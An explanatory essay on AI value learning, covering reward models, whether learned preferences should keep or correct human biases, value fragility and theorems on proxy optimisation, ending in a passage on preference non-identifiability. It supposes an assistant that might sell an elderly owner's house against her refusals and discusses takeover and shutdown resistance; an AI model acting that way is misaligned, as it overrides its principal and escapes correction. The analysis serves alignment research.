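# Value fragility and whether AI value learning should preserve or correct human preferences

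## Value learning and the problem of biased preferences

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour, statements or feedback, instead of giving it a fixed goal. This is appealing because nobody has managed to write down everything people care about, and even a small error in a hand-written goal can lead to bad results once a capable system pursues it. People do, however, regularly show what they want through what they buy, refuse, complain about and go back to.

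People also make mistakes, often systematic ones, which makes value learning difficult. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, reports an example from the researcher Owain Evans. Someone promises to clean the house but goes to a party instead when a friend suggests it at the last minute. Evans asks whether this reflects a bias or a value of living for the moment. The person's behavior would look the same to an observer in either case.

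### From choices to a utility function

Paul Christiano, who helped develop ways to train AI systems on human feedback, divides value learning into three steps. The system observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to make the world better according to those preferences, perhaps asking questions as it goes. Most of the difficulty is in the second step. It requires a model of how people choose, and it usually produces a utility function (often called a reward function in machine learning), which gives each outcome a number. The system then tries to make that number as high as possible.

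A common model of choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every option has a hidden score $r$, and that a person picks option $i$ over option $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being picked. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88 percent. To learn the scores, engineers collect many picks and adjust the scores to make those picks as probable as possible under the model. For chatbots, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the options are two answers to the same prompt, and a "reward model" learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as economists'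 binary logit model and adds that the reward model only approximates human preferences, since nobody observes the true reward.

Value learning produces a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what people value, and the system optimises that proxy instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons". Comparisons do not fully determine the model's scores, because the formula that predicts people's choices from those scores gives the same predictions if ten is added to every score.

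The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones. If a tea drinker occasionally ticks "coffee" by accident, the fitting averages out those errors. But if someone leans toward an option every time for a bad reason, that option gets a higher score, so the model cannot distinguish a consistent bias from a strong preference.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older relative of this method, infers a reward function that would explain a person's observed actions. It has a similar weakness. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) points out that it assumes the person is already close to optimal, which is a poor description of anyone still learning the task. The paper models a person who improves over time and proves that a system can recover the person's preferences in some such settings, but that no guarantee is possible in others.

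Asking people what they prefer may not avoid these problems. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better through a record of choices than through written instructions, because they had trouble putting the preferences into words. The advantage was largest for the people whose choices showed the most behavioural quirks, and these are the people whose choices one would least want to copy without thinking. The paper acknowledges that when words and choices diverge, the person's true preferences may be unclear.

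If the aim is only to match a person, their biases need not matter much, because a perfectly accurate model of them reproduces their errors too. But the hope for value learning is usually larger. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes this larger aim as learning a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a more capable system can do better for them than they could do for themselves. Doing better requires an error model, an account of where people go wrong. Christiano argues that this model determines which parts of a person's behaviour the system discards and, by implication, which parts it keeps. Christiano writes that "the error model isn't an afterthought", and thinks a simple one is good enough for driving from one place to another but probably hopeless for designing a city.

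### Preferences standing in for values

A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one thing over another, whether or not the person would endorse it on reflection. A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, so that failing to provide it is a loss by that person's own standards. A bias is a systematic influence on choice or judgment that does not express what the person values. At best, an AI system can learn a person's preferences from choices and ratings, and any of those preferences may come from a value, a bias, or both.

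People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or act on. For example, a nervous flyer might wish the fear would go away.

Alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, seldom makes these distinctions. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four heavily cited papers on learning from human feedback, and kept the 94 that treat value alignment as a central concern. Two readers scored each paper against a list of questions. They judged that 79 percent of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82 percent use preferences as a stand-in for values, and only 9 percent base values on principles instead. They also found that 90 percent treat values as measurable and 87 percent use some form of utility maximisation.

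These percentages are rougher than they look. The readers agreed 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected from chance, was only 0.22. It was 0.47 for the question about preferences and principles. The choice of starting papers also affects the results. A sample of papers that cite work on learning from preferences will include many that use preferences, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the prevalence of utility maximisation unsurprising. The 82 and 87 percent figures therefore describe one tradition, admittedly the dominant one, better than they describe the whole field. The finding about definitions is less affected by how the papers were chosen, because a paper that trains on preferences can still define values.

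*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also observes that researchers rarely address the difference between values and preferences explicitly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), on which Smart and colleagues build, calls this habit "preferentist" and traces it to three assumptions: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that a system aligned with people's preferences will be safe and in accord with their values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the mathematics, arguing that utility functions and preference orderings cannot easily separate enduring values from fleeting preferences. A utility function assigns one number to each outcome and does not record which of the two that number came from.

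### An owner who will not sell

Suppose an AI assistant manages the affairs of an elderly woman who owns the family house. Similar houses nearby sell for £350,000. Buyers have offered her £380,000 and then £400,000, and she has refused both. She once said she would want £700,000 even to think about it. The assistant has to work out what she wants.

One reading is that she is attached to the house. For *‘It’s where I belong’*, Gibson, Brittain and colleagues (2024) interviewed 46 people aged 80 and over in North East England about their homes, and this kind of attachment came up throughout the answers. Ned, who was 80, said, "It's everything, really. I just want to die here." People spoke of freedom, security and neighbours who would notice if the blinds stayed down. The study recruited people who were still living at home, so it excluded anyone who had moved out and was glad of it. But the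 preference is common. *Middle aged and older adult’s perspectives of their own home environment*, a review of 46 qualitative papers with 5,183 participants, opens with the observation that most people want to stay in their homes as long as possible.

The other reading is that she overvalues the house because it is hers. Economists call this the endowment effect. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an experiment on it with 77 students and coffee mugs. The experimenters gave one group mugs and asked what price they would sell at, and asked a second group what they would pay for a mug. A third group, the choosers, had no mug and said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers face the same decision, since both end up with either a mug or the cash. Yet the median seller wanted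 $7.12 and the median chooser $3.12, close to the median buyer's $2.87.

Kahneman and colleagues also report a study in which students who had just received a pen did not rate pens as more attractive than their classmates did, but 56 percent of them chose the pen over two chocolate bars, against 24 percent of the others. They conclude that owning something mainly makes it more painful to give up, without making it more appealing. They explain this by loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than equal gains. The effect has held up better than that explanation. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) found the effect again for lotteries in surveys of 4,000 US adults, but found little evidence linking it to loss aversion over risky prospects.

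Similar effects appear when people sell their homes. Genesove and Mayer, in *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior*, studied flat owners in Boston in the 1990s who faced selling for less than they had paid. These owners raised their asking prices by 25 to 35 percent of the shortfall, and the effect was twice as large for people who lived in their flats as for investors. Danish sales from 1992 to 2016 showed a similar pattern, with losses weighing about 2.5 times as much as gains, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How This Psychological Effect Skews Home Prices*. Both studies measure losses against the price that sellers originally paid, so a woman who bought her house decades ago for a fraction of its present value faces no such loss. The mug experiment is a closer comparison for her, although the mugs had none of the personal history of a house where someone has brought up children.

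A little notation helps to show what the assistant is up against. Let $h$ be what the house is worth to the owner by her own lights, memories included, and let $b$ be whatever mere ownership adds to her price. She refuses an offer $p$ whenever

$$p < h + b$$

The assistant learns about the sum from her refusals. If the £700,000 is all $h$, she is right to turn down £400,000. If the ratio from the mug experiment carried over to houses, which is very uncertain, she would value the house at about £307,000 when choosing afresh, and £400,000 would be a very good offer.

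An assistant that preserves her preference sets $b$ to zero. It declines the offers on her behalf and plans her finances around staying, which might mean paying for a gardener or a stairlift, as some of Gibson and colleagues' participants did. An assistant that corrects her preference estimates $b$ and subtracts it. A mild version would put the offer to her again as a chooser would see it, asking whether she would take the house or the money if she had neither. A stronger version would treat the sale as what she really wants and arrange it, along with a flat that has no stairs.

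Each policy can go wrong. Deletion error is treating a valid value as a bias, so that the system doesn't pursue it. Here the owner would end up in a sensible flat with money in the bank, but without what another interviewee, Mary, called "my sanctuary". Retention error is treating a bias or mistake as a value, so that the system pursues it. The owner would then go on climbing stairs that wear her out, with most of her wealth tied up in the building, because of a quirk about owning things. Either error can be partial, because the true $b$ may well be neither zero nor the whole gap.

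Her meta-preferences might help. If she says she wishes she were less sentimental about the place, that is some justification for discounting the refusals. But she might equally say that she doesn't want anyone to talk her out of being sentimental.

### Armstrong's choice

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has worked on combining a person's many conflicting preferences into one utility function, and so had to take a position on cases like this. Armstrong did so in 2019, in a short essay called *The low cost of human preference incoherence*. Many philosophers aim for elegant simplicity in such a synthesis. Armstrong tends to preserve people's quirks and even their biases, and gives as the main reason a feeling that value is fragile, roughly that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values yields outcomes of little worth by the right ones. Hence the fear of "losing a valid preference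 more than allowing an illegitimate bias" to pass as one. (The essay's other reason is that biases may be cheap to satisfy.)

In the terms used above, Armstrong judges deletion error worse than retention error. This rule applies to cases of doubt and does not imply that quirks generally turn out to be values. It also does not specify how much worse deletion is, or how confident a system must be that something is a bias before dropping it. Armstrong presents the judgment tentatively, as a feeling and a tendency, and offers no proof in that essay.

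Later that year, Armstrong made a similar remark in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He argued that the risk of losing valuable preferences outweighs any gain in "simplicity or elegance". This time he was criticizing reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by revising preferences and meta-preferences until they all agree. In the notes that the institute published with the episode, he objects that very simple preferences reach this state most easily, so the search for it favors discarding preferences.

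Someone could accept the second remark and reject the first. A philosopher who wants the house owner's preferences to be tidy might discount her attachment to the house because it fits badly with her other wishes. A behavioural economist who doesn't care about tidiness might discount it because it resembles how students behave with mugs in experiments. Armstrong can answer the philosopher with the remark about elegance, but he needs the claim about fragility to answer the economist.

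## What it means for human value to be fragile

Armstrong's essay relies on a claim that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, made ten years earlier in *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky argued that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits human morality in detail. In his view, the system must also inherit what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use when they revise their morals.

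### One wrong digit

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind that cared about almost everything people care about, but didn't share their dislike of repetition, might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. In his second example, a mind that doesn't care whether its feelings are about something real might keep feeling that it had helped a friend or made a discovery when it had done neither. In his third, a machine that doesn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

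Yudkowsky argues that endless repetition is pointless only to a creature with human boredom, which he regards as an accident of evolution. Even a very intelligent system would not find repetition pointless if it lacked that boredom. Most goal-maximising systems, in his view, would explore for as long as exploring improved their results, and then stick with the best option they had found. They would have no reason to reintroduce boredom.

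Yudkowsky writes that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow would. So a system might delete a valid preference harmlessly, but it may be unable to distinguish harmless deletions from ones that would destroy all value. The essay leaves out most of the supporting argument. Yudkowsky says that the conclusion rests on about 75 percent of his earlier blog posts, which would take more than a day to summarise.

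The fragility of human value is often compared to dialling a telephone number. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment research), points out that dialling nine digits out of ten correctly does not connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend. The entry also distinguishes fragility from complexity, since people often confuse the two. Complexity is the claim that a few simple rules cannot sum up human values. They have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest computer program able to print them out would be long. Fragility is the claim that losing a small part of the rules that make up human values could lead to results most people would find unacceptable.

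Complexity and fragility do not imply each other. A telephone number is simple but fragile, since changing one digit makes it the wrong number. A photograph with millions of pixels is complex, but nobody would notice if one of them changed colour.

The difference between complexity and fragility matters for value learning, which mainly addresses complexity. Another entry, *Complexity of value*, considers an AI that cannot learn anything more about people once it is built, and concludes that its goals would have to contain a great deal of data. A system that learns from people can collect that data as it goes. But if human value is fragile, a small error in what the system learns would lead to the wrong outcome just as surely as the same error programmed in by an engineer.

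### Slightly different values, pursued very hard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried in 2024 to state the idea more exactly. In his broad version, value fragility is the claim that if any two agents' values differ slightly even after reflection, we should expect a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values to be quite poor by the other's. An agent's values after reflection, or idealised values, are the consistent ones it would endorse after thinking things through under good conditions.

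This definition doesn't require one of the agents to be a machine. If value is fragile in general, two people might each find the other's ideal universe close to worthless.

Whether that happens also depends on what Carlsmith calls extremely non-convergent reflection, the claim that two agents who start with slightly different desires and convictions will still differ at least somewhat after reflecting. Value fragility could be true while this claim is false. A wide range of starting points might lead to the same values on reflection, even though any small difference that did remain would be disastrous. The claim could also be true while value fragility is false, if people ended up with slightly different values that were all fairly good by one another's standards. Convergence would be reassuring for value learning, because a system that started with a somewhat wrong picture of someone's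 preferences, and then reflected as that person would, might still arrive at the right values.

Carlsmith also gives cases in which fragility fails. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be perfectly happy in a universe that another agent had filled with paperclips, though the second agent would be much less happy with a universe containing just one. Someone who mainly wants no suffering to exist could be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or rocks. And if A cares somewhat about how well things go by B's standards, A's ideal future probably contains something B values.

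An AI that values only paperclips produces little that people want even if it optimises weakly, because its values are so far from human ones. Carlsmith thinks it is less obvious how hard an AI must optimise for the difference to matter when two sets of values are similar. His example is an AI that is helpful, harmless and honest and one that has slightly odd versions of those three ideas. The two would mostly behave alike in ordinary situations. On his account, extreme optimisation makes them diverge by pushing the world into unusual states where satisfying one set of values no longer satisfies the other. He regards it as an open question how extreme the optimisation must be, and also whether advanced AI systems will pursue anything that single-mindedly.

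Carlsmith could not find a strong argument for the common intuition that the danger shrinks if power stays divided among many agents. If a thousand agents divided up the universe and each optimised its own share intensely, a person might find every share worthless unless one of the agents held exactly that person's values.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks that debates about fragility often go wrong because "is value fragile?" is an incomplete question. Fragility here means how much the goodness of the outcome changes when something about the starting point changes, so measuring it requires specifying what changes and what happens afterwards. Altering the utility function of a system that maximises it without limit is a different test from altering the training of a system that learns by trial and error. The answer also changes if the same flawed goal is given to a milder optimiser,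 or to a society that manages its machines well. Turner suspects that people who expect one system to take over quickly say value is fragile, that people who expect many correctable systems say it is not, and that the two groups may not disagree about human values at all.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, would focus on what counts as a small change. Two descriptions of what people want may look almost identical to a person but be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, or the reverse. Wentworth therefore asks under which measures of distance human value is fragile.

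The change that matters for Armstrong's argument is the loss of one thing that somebody values. Mathematical work on incomplete goals covers nearly the same case.

### What happens to something the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who gives a robot a goal. The world has $L$ attributes that the person cares about, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person's true utility depends on all $L$ attributes, but the proxy they give the robot depends on only some of them.

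Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy contains only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can go below zero. Total utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises at first and peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Utility is now about 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same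 rise and fall in their own version of the example, and find that utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever pair of attributes goes into the proxy.

They prove that this pattern is general. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could score higher by reducing it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does include, so the state would not be final. The robot therefore uses up omitted attributes to improve the included ones, rather than just neglecting them.

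Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the floors are. In the example above, well-being could not fall below zero, which limited the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which there is no such limit. It requires that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of states that available resources allow and that have utility of at least $u$ is compact. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or takes utility below $u$. If this condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute ends with utility below any given level, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true for any method of optimisation.

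Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Suppose that there are two attributes with $x + y \le 10$ and that true utility is

$$U(x,y) = -\left(e^{-x} + e^{-y}\right)$$

so that each extra unit of either attribute helps less than the one before. The proxy is $x$ alone. At $x = y = 5$, utility is about $-0.01$, almost as good as it can possibly get. If the floor for $y$ is 0, the robot ends at $x = 10$ with a utility of about $-1$. With a floor of $-5$ it ends at about $-148$, and with a floor of $-10$ at about $-22{,}000$. The proxy goes up the whole way.

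This is a mathematical version of deletion error, and it explains how what Armstrong worries about could happen. A system that drops a real value from its goal has the same incentive to sacrifice that value as the recommender has to sacrifice well-being.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the mechanism but argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only when the floors are low, and in practice they may not be. Neth's example has two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can go below zero. True utility is $x + y$, the limit on resources is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a utility of 6, but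 a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, for a utility of 4, even though the example satisfies compactness.

The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. Neth points out that a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He suggests two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best achievable state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. A system that maximises the proxy will then miss the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The world that started with 3 units each of happiness and beauty satisfies Actual Balance, but the world that started with 2 of each does not.

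Actual Balance is also easier to apply to a particular person. For the elderly house owner, the question is whether any life with none of her attachment to her home would be worse for her than the life she has now. The answer is plausibly yes for someone like Ned, who just wanted to die at home. But if the owner's refusals come only from the endowment effect, the assistant has left out nothing that matters to her and the theorem doesn't apply. The assistant therefore can't use the theorem, which only shows what would follow from deleting a value, to tell whether her refusals express one.

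Neth also notes that these results concern the long run and do not indicate how soon things turn bad. They cover only proxies that omit attributes, not those that include every attribute but weigh them too simply, or those that track something merely correlated with what people want.

### Proxies that pass the test

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider a goal that may include everything humans value. They imagine researchers who train a powerful agent, check that its values are similar enough to human values, and then deploy it. Let $f$ be the human value of each state of the world and $g$ the value the agent assigns to it. They ask whether $g$ can pass the check and still lead to disaster.

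To answer it they define an optimiser. This is a rule that takes a value function $g$, a starting spread of probability over states, and an amount of power $k$, and returns a new spread of probability. At $k = 0$ nothing changes. As $k$ grows, the average value of $g$ never falls. As $k$ goes to infinity, nearly all the probability moves to states where $g$ is close to its maximum, and the average of $g$ approaches that maximum too. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the starting probability $p(x)$ of each state by $e^{k g(x)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

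$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

Cross and colleagues call $g$ catastrophic if unlimited optimisation for it drives the average of $f$ to the lowest possible level. They call it $\eta$-catastrophic if the average of $f$ ends up at or below some level $\eta$ that is less than the best achievable. Both definitions are demanding because the result must hold for every starting spread and every optimiser, so a value function that fails the condition under even one optimiser does not count.

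In one example, an agent controls a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People most want both trains to go straight. A single unnecessary turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State of the junction | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

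The agent agrees with people about three states out of four, so it passes any check that tolerates 25 percent disagreement. Suppose all four states start out equally likely and a Boltzmann optimiser with power $k$ optimises for the agent's values. At $k = 0$, the chance of a crash is 25 percent and the average human value is 0.5. At $k = 10$, the chance of a crash rises to about 70 percent and the average human value falls to about 0.26. At $k = 50$, a crash is more than 99 percent likely. If the optimiser used human values instead, it would raise the average to about 0.87 at $k = 10$.

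Cross and colleagues then prove a general result for worlds with a finite number of states, where values run from 0 to 1 and the check limits the share of states on which $f$ and $g$ may differ. If people regard no state as perfect and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass if the check allows even one wrong state. As in the table, the proxy copies human values exactly, except that it gives the worst state a score of 1. With 20 switches instead of two, a junction has more than a million configurations, so the check would have to exclude an error rate of one in a million.

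A catastrophic proxy is a little easier to detect if people consider some states perfect. If human values take at least three levels, the proxy must get every perfect state wrong as well as the worst one. Otherwise the agent and people would share a favourite state, and some optimiser would choose it. If 9 states out of 100 are perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass only if the check allows at least 10 percent disagreement.

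The result is worse in the continuous version, where a state is a point in a box with any number of dimensions, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms, and value changes without jumps. The researchers sample states and confirm that $f$ and $g$ differ by more than $\alpha$ with probability less than $\beta$. Some catastrophic proxy passes this test however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, and whatever human values are like. Cross and colleagues construct one by taking human values and adding a very thin spike at the worst state. The spike can be thin enough that sampling almost never hits it, but an unlimited optimiser will still find it.

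Their result about attributes bears most directly on whether to preserve preferences. It assumes that the agent's value function includes every attribute people care about, and that more of any attribute raises both the agent's score and the human one. The two functions may differ only in the rates at which they trade one attribute against another. Because no attribute is missing, Yudkowsky's boredom example and the theorem about omitted attributes do not apply.

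The agent can still do great harm. Cross and colleagues consider the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which increasing one attribute requires reducing another. They show that every point on the frontier is the unique optimum of some proxy that increases in all the attributes. If the feasible states are bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic proxy of this kind therefore exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth $\eta$ or less to people. At worst, optimizing such a proxy leads to the worst point on the frontier.

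Suppose an agent buys the ingredients and prepares the meals for a restaurant, and has learned that both the number of meals and customer satisfaction matter. More expensive ingredients make the meals better but reduce how many it can serve. The cheapest possible menu serves the most people and satisfies none of them, but it lies on the frontier because the restaurant cannot improve satisfaction without serving fewer meals. A proxy can therefore score this menu highest even if it always gives a higher score for more satisfaction, other things equal.

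Even when human value is a simple weighted sum, an agent with the wrong weights can lose half of it. Suppose that two attributes $a$ and $b$ cannot be negative and can add up to at most 10. People value $2a + b$, but the agent maximises $a + 2b$. People would choose $a = 10$, which is worth 20 to them. The agent chooses $b = 10$, which is worth 10 to them.

A proxy of this kind at least leads to the frontier and wastes nothing. It can reach the worst state in the feasible set only if that set has a shape that Cross and colleagues describe as possible but not very natural. But the result complicates Armstrong's advice. An assistant could keep the house owner's attachment on its list of her preferences, give it a hundredth of its proper weight, and sell the house anyway. Preserving a value therefore requires preserving roughly how much it matters relative to everything else, which is harder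 to learn than the fact that it matters.

All of these theorems show that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that the spike in their continuous proof is not particularly natural, and that they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the check is strict enough. Estimating the probability of a bad proxy would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible value function. The obvious guess, that training favours simple functions, does not settle this, because a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it (formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine), and the right choice of language can make a given function's probability as high or as low as one likes. The theorems are therefore a good reason not to treat a passed check as proof of safety,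 but a much weaker reason to expect catastrophe.

### When a slightly wrong proxy is harmless

There is also a simple theorem on the other side. Suppose that the proxy is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state, so that $|g(x) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for every $x$. Let $x^*$ be the state that is best by human values and $y$ the state that is best according to the proxy. Then

$$f(y) \;\ge\; g(y) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; g(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; f(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

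The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $y$ has the highest proxy score. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value, no matter how powerful the optimiser is or how complicated the world is. If the railway agent's scores were all within 0.05 of the human ones, it would score the crash at most 0.05 and going straight at least 0.85, so it would not choose the crash.

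This is consistent with Cross and colleagues, whose checks limit how often the proxy is badly wrong, whereas the bound limits how wrong it ever is. The railway agent is wrong about only one state, but it is as wrong as it could be about that one. So value is robust to small errors, even if they occur in every state, but can be fragile to a large error in just one, and a strong optimiser is good at finding such errors. People can compare a proxy with their own judgment only in states they have seen or can imagine, so a learned proxy may be excellent across all of those and still fail in a state nobody thought to check. That makes fragility mainly a problem of whether a proxy generalises, meaning that it stays accurate in unfamiliar states.

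The same reasoning shows when deleting a value does limited harm. If true utility is a sum of separate terms, and the system drops a term that always adds between 0 and $m$ points, maximising the rest loses at most $m$ points. The same limit applies to wrongly adding such a term. If the house is really worth £700,000 to its owner, selling it for £400,000 loses her £300,000 of value, which is serious but limited.

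One omission causes ruin only under stronger conditions than this. In the example with diminishing returns and low floors, the omitted attribute can become enormously bad, so no modest $m$ covers it. In Yudkowsky's boredom example, the other good things lose their worth without novelty, so omitting it puts all the value at stake, not just a separate part contributed by novelty. Whether human values are mostly like the house or mostly like boredom is an empirical question about people that none of these theorems can settle.

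### Does it matter for the systems people will build?

Katja Grace, who studies the long-run effects of AI, has doubted that the fragility of human value makes alignment as hard as supporters of the idea think. She suspects that the idea's appeal rests on a few examples in which somebody writes down human values by hand and forgets a whole item, such as consciousness. Systems that learn from data make different mistakes. Grace suggests that forgetting consciousness is like leaving the nostrils out of a description of a face, whereas a machine-learned impression of a face, though imperfect, usually looks very much like a face.

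A common reply is that a learned concept can judge ordinary faces well and still give its highest score to something bizarre, which is what a maximiser would pick. When researchers search without further constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of a vision network, they tend to get noise and strange patterns that no person would recognise. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected richer training data to fix much of this and give vision models roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but did not expect the same for values, and he asked how anyone would verify it. Much of their disagreement was about what safety requires. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth thought a prediction was of little use for something this dangerous without a way to check it.

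Grace's other doubt is about time. A slightly wrong goal is most frightening if an AI system with that goal suddenly takes permanent control. If AI systems instead become a large part of the world while people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on how fast people correct the errors compared with how fast the systems gain influence. The world already copes with badly aligned forces, such as corporations and political competition, through law and social pressure. Grace finds the present situation fairly alarming, but it was not obvious to her that imperfect AI would make it worse. Turner thinks this is a good argument about AI but not really one about fragility, since it leaves open how bad things would be if the errors went uncorrected.

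Carlsmith has since developed a related reply in an essay on how human-like the motivations of safe AI systems need to be. The essay responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that today's methods will produce AI systems with alien drives and that this will be fatal. Carlsmith accepts much of their argument, including that if a system has long-term goals for the world that are not exactly right, and optimises for them extremely hard, the world will end up roughly worthless by human standards. He also thinks current methods probably cannot get such goals exactly right.

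But Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should build that kind of system. He thinks the aim should be AI that follows instructions safely. The motivations that matter most for this apply to actions, such as refusing to deceive people or to resist being switched off, and not to how the distant future turns out. Carlsmith thinks these motivations can have considerable flaws and still work. He compares them to image classifiers, which fall for doctored pictures that would not fool a person but are still reliable enough for many real uses. The system only has to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

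Carlsmith still worries that a system with some long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its scruples happen not to rule out. Strange motivations are also harder to predict in new situations, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them in machines smarter than people. But he argues that this danger is different from value fragility, and that the good behaviour of existing systems is at least some evidence against this danger.

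If he is right, how much fragility matters depends on what a value learner is for. Armstrong's project is exposed to it because it combines a person's preferences into a single utility function for a powerful system to maximise. An assistant that has to ask the house owner before it signs anything is less exposed, because if it badly misjudges her attachment to the place, she will probably say no.

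## How to tell a bias from a value

An assistant following Armstrong's advice would keep every preference it is unsure about, so it needs a way to become sure. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching a person cannot on its own settle whether a preference is a bias or a value, even for an observer who already knows everything the person would ever do. If the house owner also refuses good offers for her car and her old furniture, perhaps she overvalues whatever she owns, and if she sells those happily, perhaps the house is special, but neither pattern would settle it.

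### One set of choices, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. A reward function $R$ gives a number to every action in every situation, and a planner $p$ turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The behaviour is a policy $\pi$, a complete list of what the person would do in each situation. A planner and a reward function explain the behaviour if

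$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer in their proof knows all of $\pi$, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would not help. But $\pi$ is the only known quantity in the equation, and the planner and the reward function are both unknown. Any reward function fits if the planner ignores rewards and always produces $\pi$.

Three explanations fit any behaviour. The first three rows of this table apply them to the owner who turns down £400,000, and the fourth row gives the explanation a behavioural economist might offer.

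| Explanation | How she chooses | What she wants | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | Refusing scores 1, selling scores 0 | Refuse the offer |
| Fully anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Refusing scores −1, selling scores 0 | Sell the house |
| Indifferent | Refuses whatever the rewards are | Everything scores 0 | Nothing helps or harms her |
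| Partly biased | Adds too much for things she owns | The house is worth £307,000 to her | Sell the house |

All four explanations predict the same refusal. In *Humans have no values*, Armstrong also lists a candidate that takes the plausible explanation, whichever it is, and reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward.

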